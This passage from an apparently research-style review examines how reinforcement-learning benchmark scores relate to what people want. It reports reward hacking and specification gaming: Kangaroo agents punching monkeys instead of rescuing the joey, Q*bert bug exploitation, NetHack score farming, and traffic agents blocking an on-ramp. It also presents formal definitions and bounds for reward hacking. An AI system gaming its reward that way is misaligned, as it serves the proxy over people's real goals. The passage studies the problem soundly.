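| Decision-tree agent, with guidance | 4,050 | 134 | yes |
| PPO, older game settings | 13,297 | 444 | not reported |

The unguided agent scores nearly as much as the human reference, although it never does what the story of the game asks.

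But the guided agent, which does rescue the joey, scored higher still, so fighting on the bottom floor was not the best way to earn points, at least for agents with this much training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra reward, because Delfosse and colleagues also removed some inputs and actions from the guided agent. PPO scored about 17 times as much under the older settings as under the newer ones. The older settings include clipping and don't randomly repeat the agent's last action. Without a description of how the PPO agent played with those settings, we can't tell whether its 13,297 points came from rescues, from fighting monkeys or from both.

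*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) also reports that Kangaroo agents prioritize killing enemies over rescuing the child. Their team overlaps with Delfosse's, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

Adding a reward to correct one unwanted behaviour can produce another. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues first gave their agent an extra reward based on its distance from the next two flags. It learned to stop between the flags and stay there, so they had to add a reward for speed.

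### Is a high-scoring trick a fault?

One can reply that a high Atari score is the goal of the game, not a stand-in for something else. The score is on the screen during play, and people have always competed over it. *OCAtari* (2023), a toolkit for locating objects in Atari games, begins its description of Kangaroo by giving the goal as "to score as many points as you can" while rescuing the baby. On that reading, an agent that keeps punching monkeys is playing well, and researchers who correct it are imposing their own preference.

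Human players have used similar tricks. Experts at the arcade game Asteroids used to leave one rock drifting and hunt flying saucers for points instead of clearing the screen. In Breakout, the best strategy is to knock a hole through one side of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. One of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agents also found this strategy, which people usually call clever. Like the Q*bert jump, it is a legal way to collect points quickly, so a trick can't be a fault just because it is unexpected or scores well.

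The reply is strong for legal tricks but weaker for the Q*bert bug, because few people would call making the game malfunction good play. Its strength also depends on the game. In NetHack, a dungeon game outside the Atari collection, the goal is to complete a long quest that ends in "Ascension", and the score is only a by-product. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. It attributes this to the use of the score as a substitute for progress towards Ascension.

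For a learned reward, whether the Q*bert loop is a score exploit depends on what the people giving feedback want. If they want the highest score by any legal means, the loop is intended behaviour and the benchmark reward grades it correctly. It is an exploit if they want the agent to change the colour of the cubes and stay on the pyramid, which is the goal Christiano and colleagues gave their raters.

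### How common the exploits are

A single well-documented case, such as the agent that collected a million points from blinking platforms in Q*bert, proves that a score has a flaw. But the cases don't show how often agents exploit such flaws, because researchers write about strange behaviour when they notice it and rarely report that they watched an agent and saw nothing unusual. Some flaws may also go unnoticed because nobody watched the agent play.

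Chrabaszcz and colleagues come closest to giving a rate at which agents exploit bugs. They ran two evolution strategies three times each on eight games. For Q*bert, one of the six runs has an average score high enough to suggest that the agent used the bug. This result is weak evidence about other training algorithms, which explore differently, and no evidence about other games.

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced modified versions of Atari games because the originals give researchers no way to test for misaligned behaviour. Blüml and colleagues used the tool to make 15 games easier or slightly different, then tested agents and people on them. People scored higher on 13 of the 15 games, but the scores of IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, fell by more than half on 10.

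Such a drop can also have causes unrelated to what the score rewards, however. Delfosse and colleagues found that Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the paddle's movement matches the ball's almost perfectly. With the opponent made invisible, the agents played no better than chance. Pong's score correctly rewards winning points, but the agents had learned to win them using an unreliable cue. In Kangaroo, removing the monkeys takes away the points for punching them, so an agent that relied on those points would show a similar drop, but in this case because of what the score rewards.

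Changing only the reward would separate the two causes better. *JAXtari* (2026), an easily modified version of the Arcade Learning Environment, has a Kangaroo option that gives the agent a negative reward for punching monkeys. Researchers could train agents with and without the option, then compare how often each group reaches the joey and how many points it scores under the original rules.

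## Why a reward that matches people's intent can score lower

The rewards for the walking robots and the Atari games both count things that people may not care about, such as low motor effort or punching monkeys. Suppose a learned reward leaves these out and captures exactly what people want. An agent trained perfectly on it will score lower than an agent trained perfectly on the benchmark reward, unless its behaviour is also the best under the benchmark reward, in which case the two will tie.

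### The proof

Write the benchmark reward for each step as

R = G + Q

where G is what people want and Q is everything else. Q can be positive, like an unwanted bonus, or negative, like a penalty people wouldn't impose. If people want something that the benchmark ignores, such as a natural gait, G includes it and Q subtracts it again.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, write the reward people want as a flawed handwritten reward plus a correction, and learn the correction from preference labels. This is the same split, rearranged to give the intended reward, so their correction is −Q in the notation used here.

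Let J_R(π) be the average return of a policy π under R, and define J_G(π) and J_Q(π) in the same way. A return is a sum of rewards, so for every policy

J_R(π) = J_G(π) + J_Q(π)

Let π_R be the policy with the highest possible J_R, and π_G the policy with the highest possible J_G. No policy has a higher J_R than π_R, so π_G can't beat π_R on the benchmark. The amount by which it falls short is

J_R(π_R) − J_R(π_G) = [J_G(π_R) − J_G(π_G)] + [J_Q(π_R) − J_Q(π_G)]

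The first bracket compares the two policies on what people want. π_G is the best policy by that measure, so the bracket is zero or negative, and leaving it out can only make the right-hand side larger. This gives

0 ≤ J_R(π_R) − J_R(π_G) ≤ J_Q(π_R) − J_Q(π_G)

In words, π_G falls short by no more than the extra Q that π_R collects.

A small Q therefore means a small loss. If the Q return of every policy lies within the same range of 50 points, π_G can't fall short by more than 50 points. If people want everything that Hopper's reward encourages except low torque, Q is the control cost. For Hopper, that contributes less than a tenth of a normalised point, so ignoring torque doesn't explain why an agent scores 60 instead of 100.

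The bound depends on how much Q varies between policies, not on how large Q is. If Q is 10 points on every step of a 1,000-step episode, it adds 10,000 points to every return, and the bound is still zero.

Research on exploration bonuses has the same structure. During training, the agent receives the task reward plus a bonus for trying new things. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) points out that the best policy for the sum may not be the best for the task reward alone. But those researchers grade the agent only on the task reward, so pursuing the bonus lowers its score, whereas pursuing Q raises the score when Q is part of the grade.

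### An invented example

In this made-up task, a random policy has a benchmark return of 0 and the expert, π_R, has a return of 1,000. The third policy comes from a learned reward that is simply wrong.

| Policy | G | Q | R | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_R, best for the benchmark | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 100 |
| π_G, best for people | 900 | 20 | 920 | 92 |
| Policy from a wrong reward | 700 | 240 | 940 | 94 |

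π_G falls short of π_R by 80 points. The bound allows up to 200 − 20 = 180, so it holds. The other 100 points are what people lose if they get π_R instead of π_G, because 900 − 800 = 100. The two losses always add up to the difference in Q, so the bound also limits how much worse π_R can be for people.

The policy from the wrong reward is the worst of the three by people's standards, yet it outscores π_G, the best, by 94 to 92. It earns 200 fewer points of G than π_G but 220 more points of Q. This reversal happens whenever the gain in Q is larger than the loss in G. The wrong reward doesn't have to be strange to produce this policy. A learned reward of G + 3Q, which overrates everything people don't care about, ranks the third policy first with 1,420 points, against 1,400 for π_R and 960 for π_G. A researcher who compared two reward-learning methods by normalised score would choose the one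 that produced this reward over the one that learned G exactly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tests include a motorway task in which the flawed reward is the average speed of the traffic. Agents control a fleet of self-driving cars, and those trained on this reward learn to block the on-ramp, because the cars already on the motorway go faster if nobody can merge. The researchers grade their agents by a separate ground-truth reward. If they used average speed instead, a perfectly trained agent that let people merge could at best tie with one that blocked the ramp.

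### Which differences are harmless

Some rewards look very different from G but rank all policies in the same order. Multiplying G by a positive number produces such a reward. If R = 2G, then Q is as large as G, but every return doubles, so the best policy stays the same. Adding a constant to the reward of every step also preserves the ranking if all episodes have the same length. If they don't, it can change the best policy, as in the example of the struggling Hopper.

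A less obvious harmless change is potential-based shaping, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Reward shaping is extra reward for intermediate progress, which makes a task easier to learn. In the potential-based form, the designer gives every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential, for example a higher number closer to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

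γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number such as 0.99 by which training algorithms shrink rewards for every step of delay.

This is harmless because the extra rewards add up to a total that depends only on where the agent started, as long as the potential is zero whenever an episode ends. If γ is 1 and the agent passes through states with potentials of 0, 3 and 5 before ending in a state with potential 0, the extra rewards are 3, 2 and −5, which add up to 0. If it takes a detour through 0, 3, 1, 5 and 0, the extra rewards are 3, −2, 4 and −5, which also add up to 0. The potentials in between always cancel, leaving the last potential minus the first. With γ below 1, they cancel in the discounted total in the same way.

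The rule about the final state matters for the robot rewards. Forward speed in these rewards is the change in position divided by the duration of a step, so it has the form of a potential difference with γ = 1. But nothing resets the position to zero at the end of the episode, so the total depends on how far the robot got, as it should in a running task.

Shaping that isn't potential-based can change the best policy. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on Ng and colleagues' work, describes an agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal but rode in circles, because it earned a reward for moving towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away. Potential-based shaping would have subtracted on one half of each circle what it added on the other. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests both kinds of shaping on walking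 humanoid robots, draws a similar contrast between a bonus for being in a good state and a reward for improving on the last one. A bonus for an upright torso at every step rewards a robot for standing still, whereas the potential-based version rewards it for getting up.

Ng and colleagues show that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best. In a particular environment, more changes are safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the complete set of safe changes, which are those that leave the same actions optimal in every state.

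Sharing the same best policy is enough for training a perfect agent but not for grading imperfect ones. Suppose three agents have G returns of 900, 800 and 700, and R returns of 1,000, 850 and 870. The first agent is best under both rewards, but R puts the other two in the wrong order. A benchmark that compares half-trained agents must rank all of them correctly. Potential-based shaping also meets this stricter standard, because it preserves the order of all policies by return (Müller and Kudenko, 2025).

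Even unlimited preference labels don't always rule out harmful differences between the learned and true rewards. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 9 and 10 and learned rewards of 0, 1 and 10. A perfectly consistent teacher would give the same label to every pair under either reward. But if an agent can choose between the middle outcome and a coin flip between the other two, the coin flip is worth 5 on average under both rewards. An agent maximizing the learned reward would therefore choose the coin flip, even though the middle outcome has a true reward of 9. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and their colleagues show that labels with Bradley-Terry randomness avoid this problem, because the gap between two outcomes' rewards can be inferred from the share of wrong labels.

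### The formal definition of reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means that an agent does well on an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, called a proxy, and badly on the goal itself. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise condition for when this is possible. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

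J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

In the example above, the benchmark reward R is the proxy and G is the true reward. The policy from the wrong reward scores higher than π_G on R (940 to 920) but lower on G (700 to 900), so R and G are hackable.

A proxy can leave things out without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy pays 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two sets of cleaned rooms, although the two rewards can disagree about ties. If the proxy pays only for the attic, cleaning just the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0 on the proxy but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward. Similarly, a benchmark that ignores gait is hackable among a given set of agents only if differences in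 gait sometimes matter more to people than the differences in speed and balance that it counts.

Among all possible policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is simplest if a policy may flip a weighted coin at the start of an episode. Suppose R and G never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither is constant. They then share a best policy and a worst policy. A "60% mix" plays the best policy with a probability of 60% and the worst one otherwise. Suppose another policy has the same return as the 60% mix under R but the same return as the 40% mix under G. The 50% mix is then worse than this policy under R and better under G, which contradicts the assumption. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so R and G rank all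 policies in the same order.

The result still holds if the set contains only policies that are close to the best, so good training doesn't remove the problem. But a published comparison involves perhaps five or ten agents. Skalse and colleagues show that any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour has pairs of rewards whose rankings aren't identical but that still aren't hackable. They also stress that a hackable pair doesn't guarantee that hacking occurs. The theorem thus shows that a benchmark reward different from G must misrank some policies, but not that it misranks the ones in a given paper.

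The definition is symmetric, which Skalse and colleagues consider a weakness. They worry much less about complicated behaviour that scores low on the proxy and high on the true reward, because an agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to find it. Their example is that a dishwashing robot won't solve climate change along the way. But this assumes that the agent trains on the proxy. If the proxy is used only for grading and the agent trains on a reward close to G, training should find behaviour with a high G and a low R.

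Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also use a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs, roughly, when training on the proxy makes the agent worse than a reference policy. In the invented example, π_R would count as reward hacking only if the reference policy had a G return above 800.

### Why a learned reward can also score higher

The proof is about the best possible policies, but real training rarely finds them. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO relieved simulated needs without solving the task, although solving it would have earned more reward in every setting the study checked. HalfCheetah scores also used to be far below the maximum. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 agent that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. The "expert" at the top of a normalised scale may therefore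 score well below π_R.

When training is imperfect, an agent trained on a different reward can score higher on R than one trained on R itself. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) explains this by separating two uses of a reward function, evaluating the agent and guiding its learning. The best reward for evaluating an agent may not be the best one for guiding it if the agent's abilities are limited, but for an agent without limits, no other reward can improve on the one used for evaluation.

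Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird that looks for worms at the ends of three short corridors. The score was the number of worms eaten, and the bird could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. When no worm was within that distance, a bird rewarded only for eating had no reason to prefer one direction over another. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird hadn't taken recently, which made it explore systematically. At some planning depths, the bird with the added reward ate at least as many worms as one that planned two steps further without it. When the bird could plan eight or more steps ahead, it could always find a path to a worm, and the added reward no longer helped.

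In a second experiment, the bird could see a worm only when standing on the same square. These are the average numbers of worms per 10,000 steps:

| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 60 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.09 |
| Rewarded mostly for exploring | 745 |
| Ideal agent that remembers where it has looked | 1,153 |

The bird trained on the same quantity used to grade it did far worse than one acting at random. But Sorg and colleagues chose the exploration reward by searching for the one that led to the most worms. Preference labels aren't chosen by such a search, so the experiment shows that a large gain is possible but doesn't show that labels will produce one.

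*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) proves a related result for policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. These methods raise an option's probability at a rate that depends on its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. In one of the paper's experiments, the best option has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all the others −1. Suppose the policy starts with a probability of 0.001 for the best option and 0.1 for the mediocre one. The average reward is then −0.818, so the product is 0.1 × 1.618 for the mediocre option, 89 times the best option's 0.001 × 1.818. The policy soon picks the mediocre option almost every time, and the best one becomes so rare that it hardly affects training.

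If a faulty reward gives the mediocre option −1 instead of 0.8, the policy moves straight to the best option. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily long time if the policy is unlikely enough to choose the best option at the start. Their proof covers a single choice rather than a long episode, and it assumes exact calculations, whereas real training relies on samples. But the same thing could also happen with a robot that can either stand still for a survival bonus or learn to run. A learned reward that gives nothing for standing still is wrong by the benchmark's formula, but training on it might lead to a higher benchmark score.

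Even a reward with the same best policy can make training easier. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with better guesses about how much reward will follow each action. (These guesses are called Q-values and are unrelated to the Q in R = G + Q.) Müller and Kudenko add that the benefit depends on the starting guesses and the task's own rewards, so adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more or less helpful.

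Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar reason why some of their preference-trained agents outscored agents trained directly on the benchmark reward. Their learned reward may have been better shaped, because it gave credit to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. For example, a rater who prefers a clip of a car catching up with its rivals rewards progress before the car has overtaken any of them.

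A learned reward can lower an agent's score by disagreeing with the benchmark reward about the goal, and raise it by being easier to train on. In the invented example, π_G scores 80 points lower than π_R. Suppose training on R stops at 850, 150 points below π_R's score, and training on G stops at 890, only 30 points below π_G's. The agent trained on the learned reward then scores 40 points higher, despite the 80-point disadvantage of its goal. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the two rewards agree.

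### Limits of the argument

The proof assumes that G is a single reward function, which it may not be. The Hopper instructions could produce circular preferences, and Skalse and colleagues also point to research showing that the usual step-by-step rewards can't express every ranking of policies. Suppose a person is happy for a robot to lead with either foot but doesn't want it to keep switching. If the reward depends only on which foot leads in the current stride, a robot that leads with each foot half the time gets the average of the two rewards, so it can't score below both a robot that always leads with the left foot and one that always leads with the right. A reward function could express this preference only if it also took the previous stride as an input.

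The bound has no meaning without a G. The other half of the proof still holds, because π_R has the highest possible benchmark return whatever people want. An agent that people like better can at best match that return.

Even when G exists, preferences don't fix its units. If people's wishes count for half as many points in the invented example, the best policies stay the same but Q changes. π_R now has a Q of 1,000 − 400 = 600 and π_G has 920 − 450 = 470, so the bound drops from 180 to 130. The size of Q therefore depends on the scale chosen for G. The actual shortfall is still 80, because changing that scale doesn't affect the benchmark scores.

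Raters also differ in what they want. If one wants speed and another wants a smooth gait, each has their own G and Q, and the same agent can be π_G for one and disappoint the other. A reward model fitted to both sets of labels learns a compromise that may be neither rater's first choice. A gap between the expert's score and that of an agent trained on this reward model could come from either rater's disagreement with the benchmark or from the compromise between them.

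Finally, a low score may mean that the learned reward is bad. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their Pong labels at the start of training, the reward model sometimes learned that losing a point is bad but not that winning one is good. The agent then played endless, repetitive volleys, which nobody had asked for, so the low score was correct. Blaming a low score on the benchmark therefore requires separate evidence that people prefer the low-scoring agent.

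## Locomotion agents trained on human and on scripted labels

If people want something different from what the benchmark rewards, agents trained on their labels should tend to score lower than agents trained on scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues and three later groups have trained simulated robots on each kind of label and graded them all by benchmark return.

Scripted labels follow the benchmark's own goal, so a difference in intent can only explain why agents score lower with human labels than with scripted ones. The raters' mistakes could also explain that gap. The largest of these experiments, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, covers nine sets of recordings. With one common algorithm and a simple reward model, agents trained on the benchmark reward averaged 81.63 normalised points, those trained on scripted labels 73.7 and those trained on crowd labels 73.29.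 Nearly all of the loss therefore came from learning a reward from comparisons, whoever made them. But results varied widely between robots, algorithms and reward models, and human labels sometimes did better than scripted ones.

### Who gave the labels

Christiano and colleagues trained their agents online, so the agent practised in the simulator while raters labelled its newest behaviour. The other three groups trained theirs offline, from the D4RL recordings, without any practice in the simulator. The "medium" recordings come from a partly trained agent, "medium-replay" contains what such an agent did during its training, and "medium-expert" mixes equal amounts of partly trained and expert behaviour. The offline algorithms in these studies, IQL, CQL and TD3BC, all discourage the agent, in different ways, from relying on actions that the recordings don't cover.

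Kim, Park and colleagues labelled the clips themselves for *Preference Transformer* (2023). An, Zuo and colleagues reused those labels for Hopper and Walker2d in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), and made their own for HalfCheetah. Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 labellers, none of whom had worked in reinforcement learning or robotics.

| Study | Labellers | Human labels per task | Steps per clip |
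|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | contractors, or one of the researchers | 700 | 15 to 60 |
| Kim and colleagues | the researchers | 100 or 500 | 100 |
| An and colleagues | the researchers, plus the labels from Kim and colleagues | 100 or 500 | 100 |
| Yuan and colleagues | crowdworkers | 2,000 | 200 |

Yuan and colleagues showed the crowdworkers five worked examples per task. They also checked the labels against a small set labelled by experts and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. Someone who sincerely preferred a different style of running could fail this check, so the remaining labels lean towards the researchers' idea of the task.

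### What the instructions asked for

The written instructions give the best available evidence of what the labellers were looking for. This table lists the criteria in order of priority:

| Robot | Christiano and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | An and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | distance, then height | steady landing, then distance | same labels as Kim | steady hopping, then distance |
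| Walker2d | distance, then height | normal walking, then distance | same labels as Kim | normal walking, then distance |
| HalfCheetah | speed | not used | distance, then steady posture | normal running, then distance |
| Ant | standing upright, then speed | not used | not used | not used |

For HalfCheetah, three groups gave labellers different instructions but scored the results with nearly the same formula. The instructions from Kim and colleagues and from Yuan and colleagues also include keeping energy use low, which a labeller can't see in a video.

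Suppose one 100-step clip shows a Hopper moving at 2.5 m/s with lurching landings, and another shows it moving at 2 m/s and landing cleanly. Ignoring the tiny control cost, the benchmark reward is 350 for the lurching clip and 300 for the steady one. A scripted teacher therefore labels the lurching clip as better, while a person following Kim and colleagues' instructions chooses the steady one.

The human label contradicts the benchmark reward for the clip, but it may be a better guide to the return for a whole episode. If both clips come from the start of an episode and the lurching robot falls 50 steps later, it ends with 525 points, while the steady robot can collect 3,000. An agent that had learned the benchmark reward perfectly would also avoid the fall, because falling loses points. But an agent doesn't learn the reward perfectly from a few hundred labels, so a preference for steadiness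 can lead to a higher score even though the benchmark has no term for steadiness.

### Standing upright on Ant

Christiano and colleagues saw such an improvement on Ant. They trained agents on eight tasks: Hopper, Walker, Cheetah, Ant, a swimming robot, a reaching arm called Reacher, and two pendulum-balancing tasks. For each task they compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted ones.

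With 700 scripted labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the benchmark reward on all eight tasks, and with 1,400 they did slightly better. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. At half the efficiency, 700 human labels are about as useful as 350 scripted ones.

On Ant, however, the agent trained on human labels clearly outscored those trained on scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to their instruction that labelers put standing upright first, which they think worked as reward shaping. Early in training, when no Ant can run yet, scripted labels mostly reflect small differences in accidental movement, while a person can already reward the robot for getting into a position from which it could run. The benchmark reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but Christiano and colleagues say it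 was less useful.

The raters on Ant prioritized different behavior from what the benchmark rewards, and the benchmark score still went up, so a difference in intent doesn't have to lower the score. But the evidence is a single run with human labels, compared with the average of five runs for each number of scripted labels, and Christiano and colleagues found that training on learned rewards varies more than ordinary training. They could have tested their explanation with a scripted teacher that put standing upright first. If its labels had worked as well as the human ones, the instruction would have been enough to explain the result.

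The results on the other seven tasks don't distinguish intent from mistakes either. The researcher who labelled Reacher and Cheetah presumably knew the benchmark reward. On Hopper, progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule, and online training depends on labels for the agent's newest behaviour.

Reacher's instructions to raters do differ from the benchmark reward. The arm should keep its tip close to a target, and raters were told to judge being near for a while and then far as worse than staying at an intermediate distance. According to Christiano and colleagues, the rewards for these tasks are linear in distance. A tip that spends half the clip on the target and half 10 cm away therefore gets the same reward as one that stays 5 cm away. Scripted labels would rate the two clips equally, but a rater following the instructions would prefer the second.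 It is unknown whether this difference changed Reacher's score, because no run used scripted labels that followed the raters' rule.

### The same labels with different reward models

Kim and colleagues fitted three reward models to the same human labels. The standard model scores each step from the robot's current state and action alone. The second also includes earlier steps, using an LSTM, a network with a memory. The third, their own, uses a transformer, which also includes earlier steps and learns to weight some moments in a clip more than others. Kim and colleagues then trained agents with IQL on the medium-replay and medium-expert recordings of Hopper and Walker2d, with eight runs for each combination. The agents trained on the benchmark's reward averaged 84.37.

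| Reward model | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.60 | 62.43 |
| LSTM | 85.56 | 70.98 |
| Transformer | 80.10 | 83.72 |

With the standard model, agents scored 17 points lower when the labels came from humans instead of a script. The transformer learned from the same human labels, mistakes included, and its agents scored within a point of the benchmark-trained ones. The labellers' preference for steady landings therefore can't have lowered scores much on these recordings, unless some other advantage of the transformer made up for it. A researcher who had tried only the standard model might have blamed the drop on the labellers' mistakes or their different goals.

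The averages depend heavily on Hopper. About three quarters of the standard model's 17-point loss comes from hopper-medium-replay, where its score drops from 62.77 with scripted labels to 11.56 with human ones. The transformer averages higher with human labels only because of hopper-medium-expert, where it scores 68.96 with human labels and 39.14 with scripted ones, both with a standard deviation of about 30 points. On the other three datasets, its agents average 93.8 with scripted labels and 88.6 with human ones.

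Kim and colleagues explain in a footnote that they grade by the benchmark reward because the labellers were experts "familiar with robotics and RL domains". Expertise should reduce mistakes, but it doesn't make people want what the benchmark rewards. The experts' instructions also ranked steady landings above distance, and Kim and colleagues found that the experts' labels often disagreed with the scripted ones.

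The transformer's advantage didn't carry over to the crowd labels. When Yuan and colleagues combined it with IQL, it averaged 69.09, compared with 73.29 for the simple model. On hopper-medium-replay it scored 22.65, with a standard deviation of 0.8 over three runs. The simple model scored 87.1 with the same labels, and the agents trained on the benchmark reward scored 97.43.

A difference between what the crowdworkers wanted and what the benchmark rewards is unlikely to explain the score of 22.65. That score corresponds to a return of about 717 points, less than the 1,000 that a Hopper earns by standing still for a full episode. On average, these robots must have fallen early or drifted backwards, and the crowdworkers were instructed to mark down both. The transformer alone doesn't explain the score either, since it averaged 64.42 with scripted labels. Something went wrong when this reward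 model was combined with these labels, but the scores don't show what.

Most later studies with human labels for these robots reuse the same two collections. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses the Kim labels and describes the labelers as domain experts with specific criteria. Luu and colleagues took their pairs of locomotion clips from the Kim collection too. These studies test new methods but add no new evidence about what people want from a walking robot.

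In *DPR*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the crowd labels and argue that existing reward models are too weak to capture the preferences in them. They use a diffusion model instead, a type of network best known for generating images, and report higher benchmark scores. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests another difficulty, that the labels may mix several sets of preferences, which the tested methods struggle to capture. If so, even a better network would learn only a compromise between them, and a higher benchmark score could simply mean that the compromise is closer to the benchmark's reward function.

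### The same labels with different training algorithms

Yuan and colleagues also varied the training algorithm. These are their averages over the nine locomotion datasets:

| Training reward | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark reward | 81.63 | 78.28 | 76.45 |
| Simple model, scripted labels | 73.7 | 50.9 | 74.8 |
| Simple model, crowd labels | 73.29 | 50.14 | 51.86 |
| Transformer, scripted labels | 69.9 | 52.09 | 63.33 |
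| Transformer, crowd labels | 69.09 | 55.65 | 71.76 |

Under TD3BC, agents trained on crowd labels score 23 points lower than those trained on scripted labels with the simple model, and 8 points higher with the transformer. Under IQL, they score slightly lower with both. If the crowd's goals lowered benchmark reward by a fixed amount, the same drop should appear in every pair of rows. Under CQL, even agents trained on scripted labels score more than 25 points below the benchmark-trained ones, which shows how much the algorithm alone can matter.

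The benchmark-trained scores for TD3BC may contain copying errors. The three Walker2d scores match those for IQL to the second decimal, including the standard deviations. The hopper-medium-replay score, 64.42 with a standard deviation of 21.52, matches the IQL entry for scripted labels and the transformer.

The result for hopper-medium under TD3BC has no such duplicate. The agents trained on crowd labels with the transformer scored 99.42, while the benchmark-trained agents scored only 60.37, a difference of about 1,270 points of benchmark return. The benchmark-trained agents must have stopped well short of the best possible policy, and the learned reward was apparently easier to train on, but only with this algorithm. With IQL, the same labels and the same type of reward model gave 67.81, almost the same as the benchmark-trained agents' 67.53.

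An and colleagues did not use a reward model. They first trained a network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. For each clip, their method measures the average distance between the recorded actions and those the agent would choose at the same moments. Training makes this distance smaller for the preferred clip than for the rejected one.

They compared this direct method with the transformer reward model, using the same human labels and five runs each. The averages for the two types of recording below come from their scores for the individual robots:

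| Training signal | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | All six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark reward, CQL | 69.9 | 100.2 | 85.1 |
| Benchmark reward, IQL | 73.2 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Human labels, direct method | 55.0 | 102.8 | 78.8 |
| Human labels, transformer and IQL | 48.4 | 87.1 | 67.8 |
| Human labels, transformer and CQL | 43.0 | 81.3 | 62.2 |

The direct method beats the benchmark-trained agents on the medium-expert recordings, where half the behaviour is an expert's and imitating the preferred clips works well. It falls well behind on medium-replay. The choice of method changes the overall average by up to 17 points, again without any change in what the labellers wanted.

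An and colleagues then repeated the experiment with scripted labels. The direct method and the transformer with IQL performed about the same as before, but the transformer with CQL did much worse. If the labellers' different goals had caused most of the shortfall, the scripted labels, which follow the benchmark's own goal, should have removed most of it.

Their study also shows how much scores vary when researchers repeat an experiment. Kim and colleagues report 84.54 on hopper-medium-replay for human labels with the transformer and IQL. An and colleagues ran the published code on the published labels and got 59.7, with a standard deviation of 25.8. This 25-point drop is more than twice the 10-point difference that Kim and colleagues found between scripted and human labels for the same model and recordings.

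When An and colleagues cut the number of labels on this dataset to 200, the agents trained with the transformer and IQL stood still, although the instructions call for distance. Standing still receives a normalised score of 31, so a robot that does this appears, from its score alone, to have partly learned to hop.

### How far the agent departs from the recordings

In offline training, a good score doesn't prove that the learned reward is good. Offline algorithms keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour, so an agent can score well with a wrong reward if the recordings are good enough. Researchers call this the "survival instinct", and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids the D4RL locomotion tasks because of it.

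This may be why walker2d-medium-expert hardly distinguishes between labels. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with each of the six combinations of reward model and label source scored between 108 and 111, and agents trained on the benchmark reward scored 107.75. Including such a dataset in an average makes human and scripted labels look more alike than they are. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* uses scripted labels on the DeepMind Control Suite, so its locomotion results contain no information about people's intent.

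In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) let a robot move further from the recorded behaviour. They fitted a reward model to the crowd labels for HalfCheetah and Hopper and used it for planning. At every step, their planner starts from a policy that imitates the recordings and generates 256 random variations of its next 20 actions. It adds up the learned reward for each variation in the simulator, averages the variations with more weight on the high-scoring ones, and carries out the first action of the average. The weights are fairly even in a gentle search, but nearly all the weight goes to the top scorers in a hard one.

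These are the benchmark returns over 200 steps:

| Robot | Reward used for planning | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | learned from crowd labels | 480 | 262 |
| HalfCheetah | benchmark | 884 | 980 |
| Hopper | learned from crowd labels | 468 | 356 |
| Hopper | benchmark | 575 | 396 |

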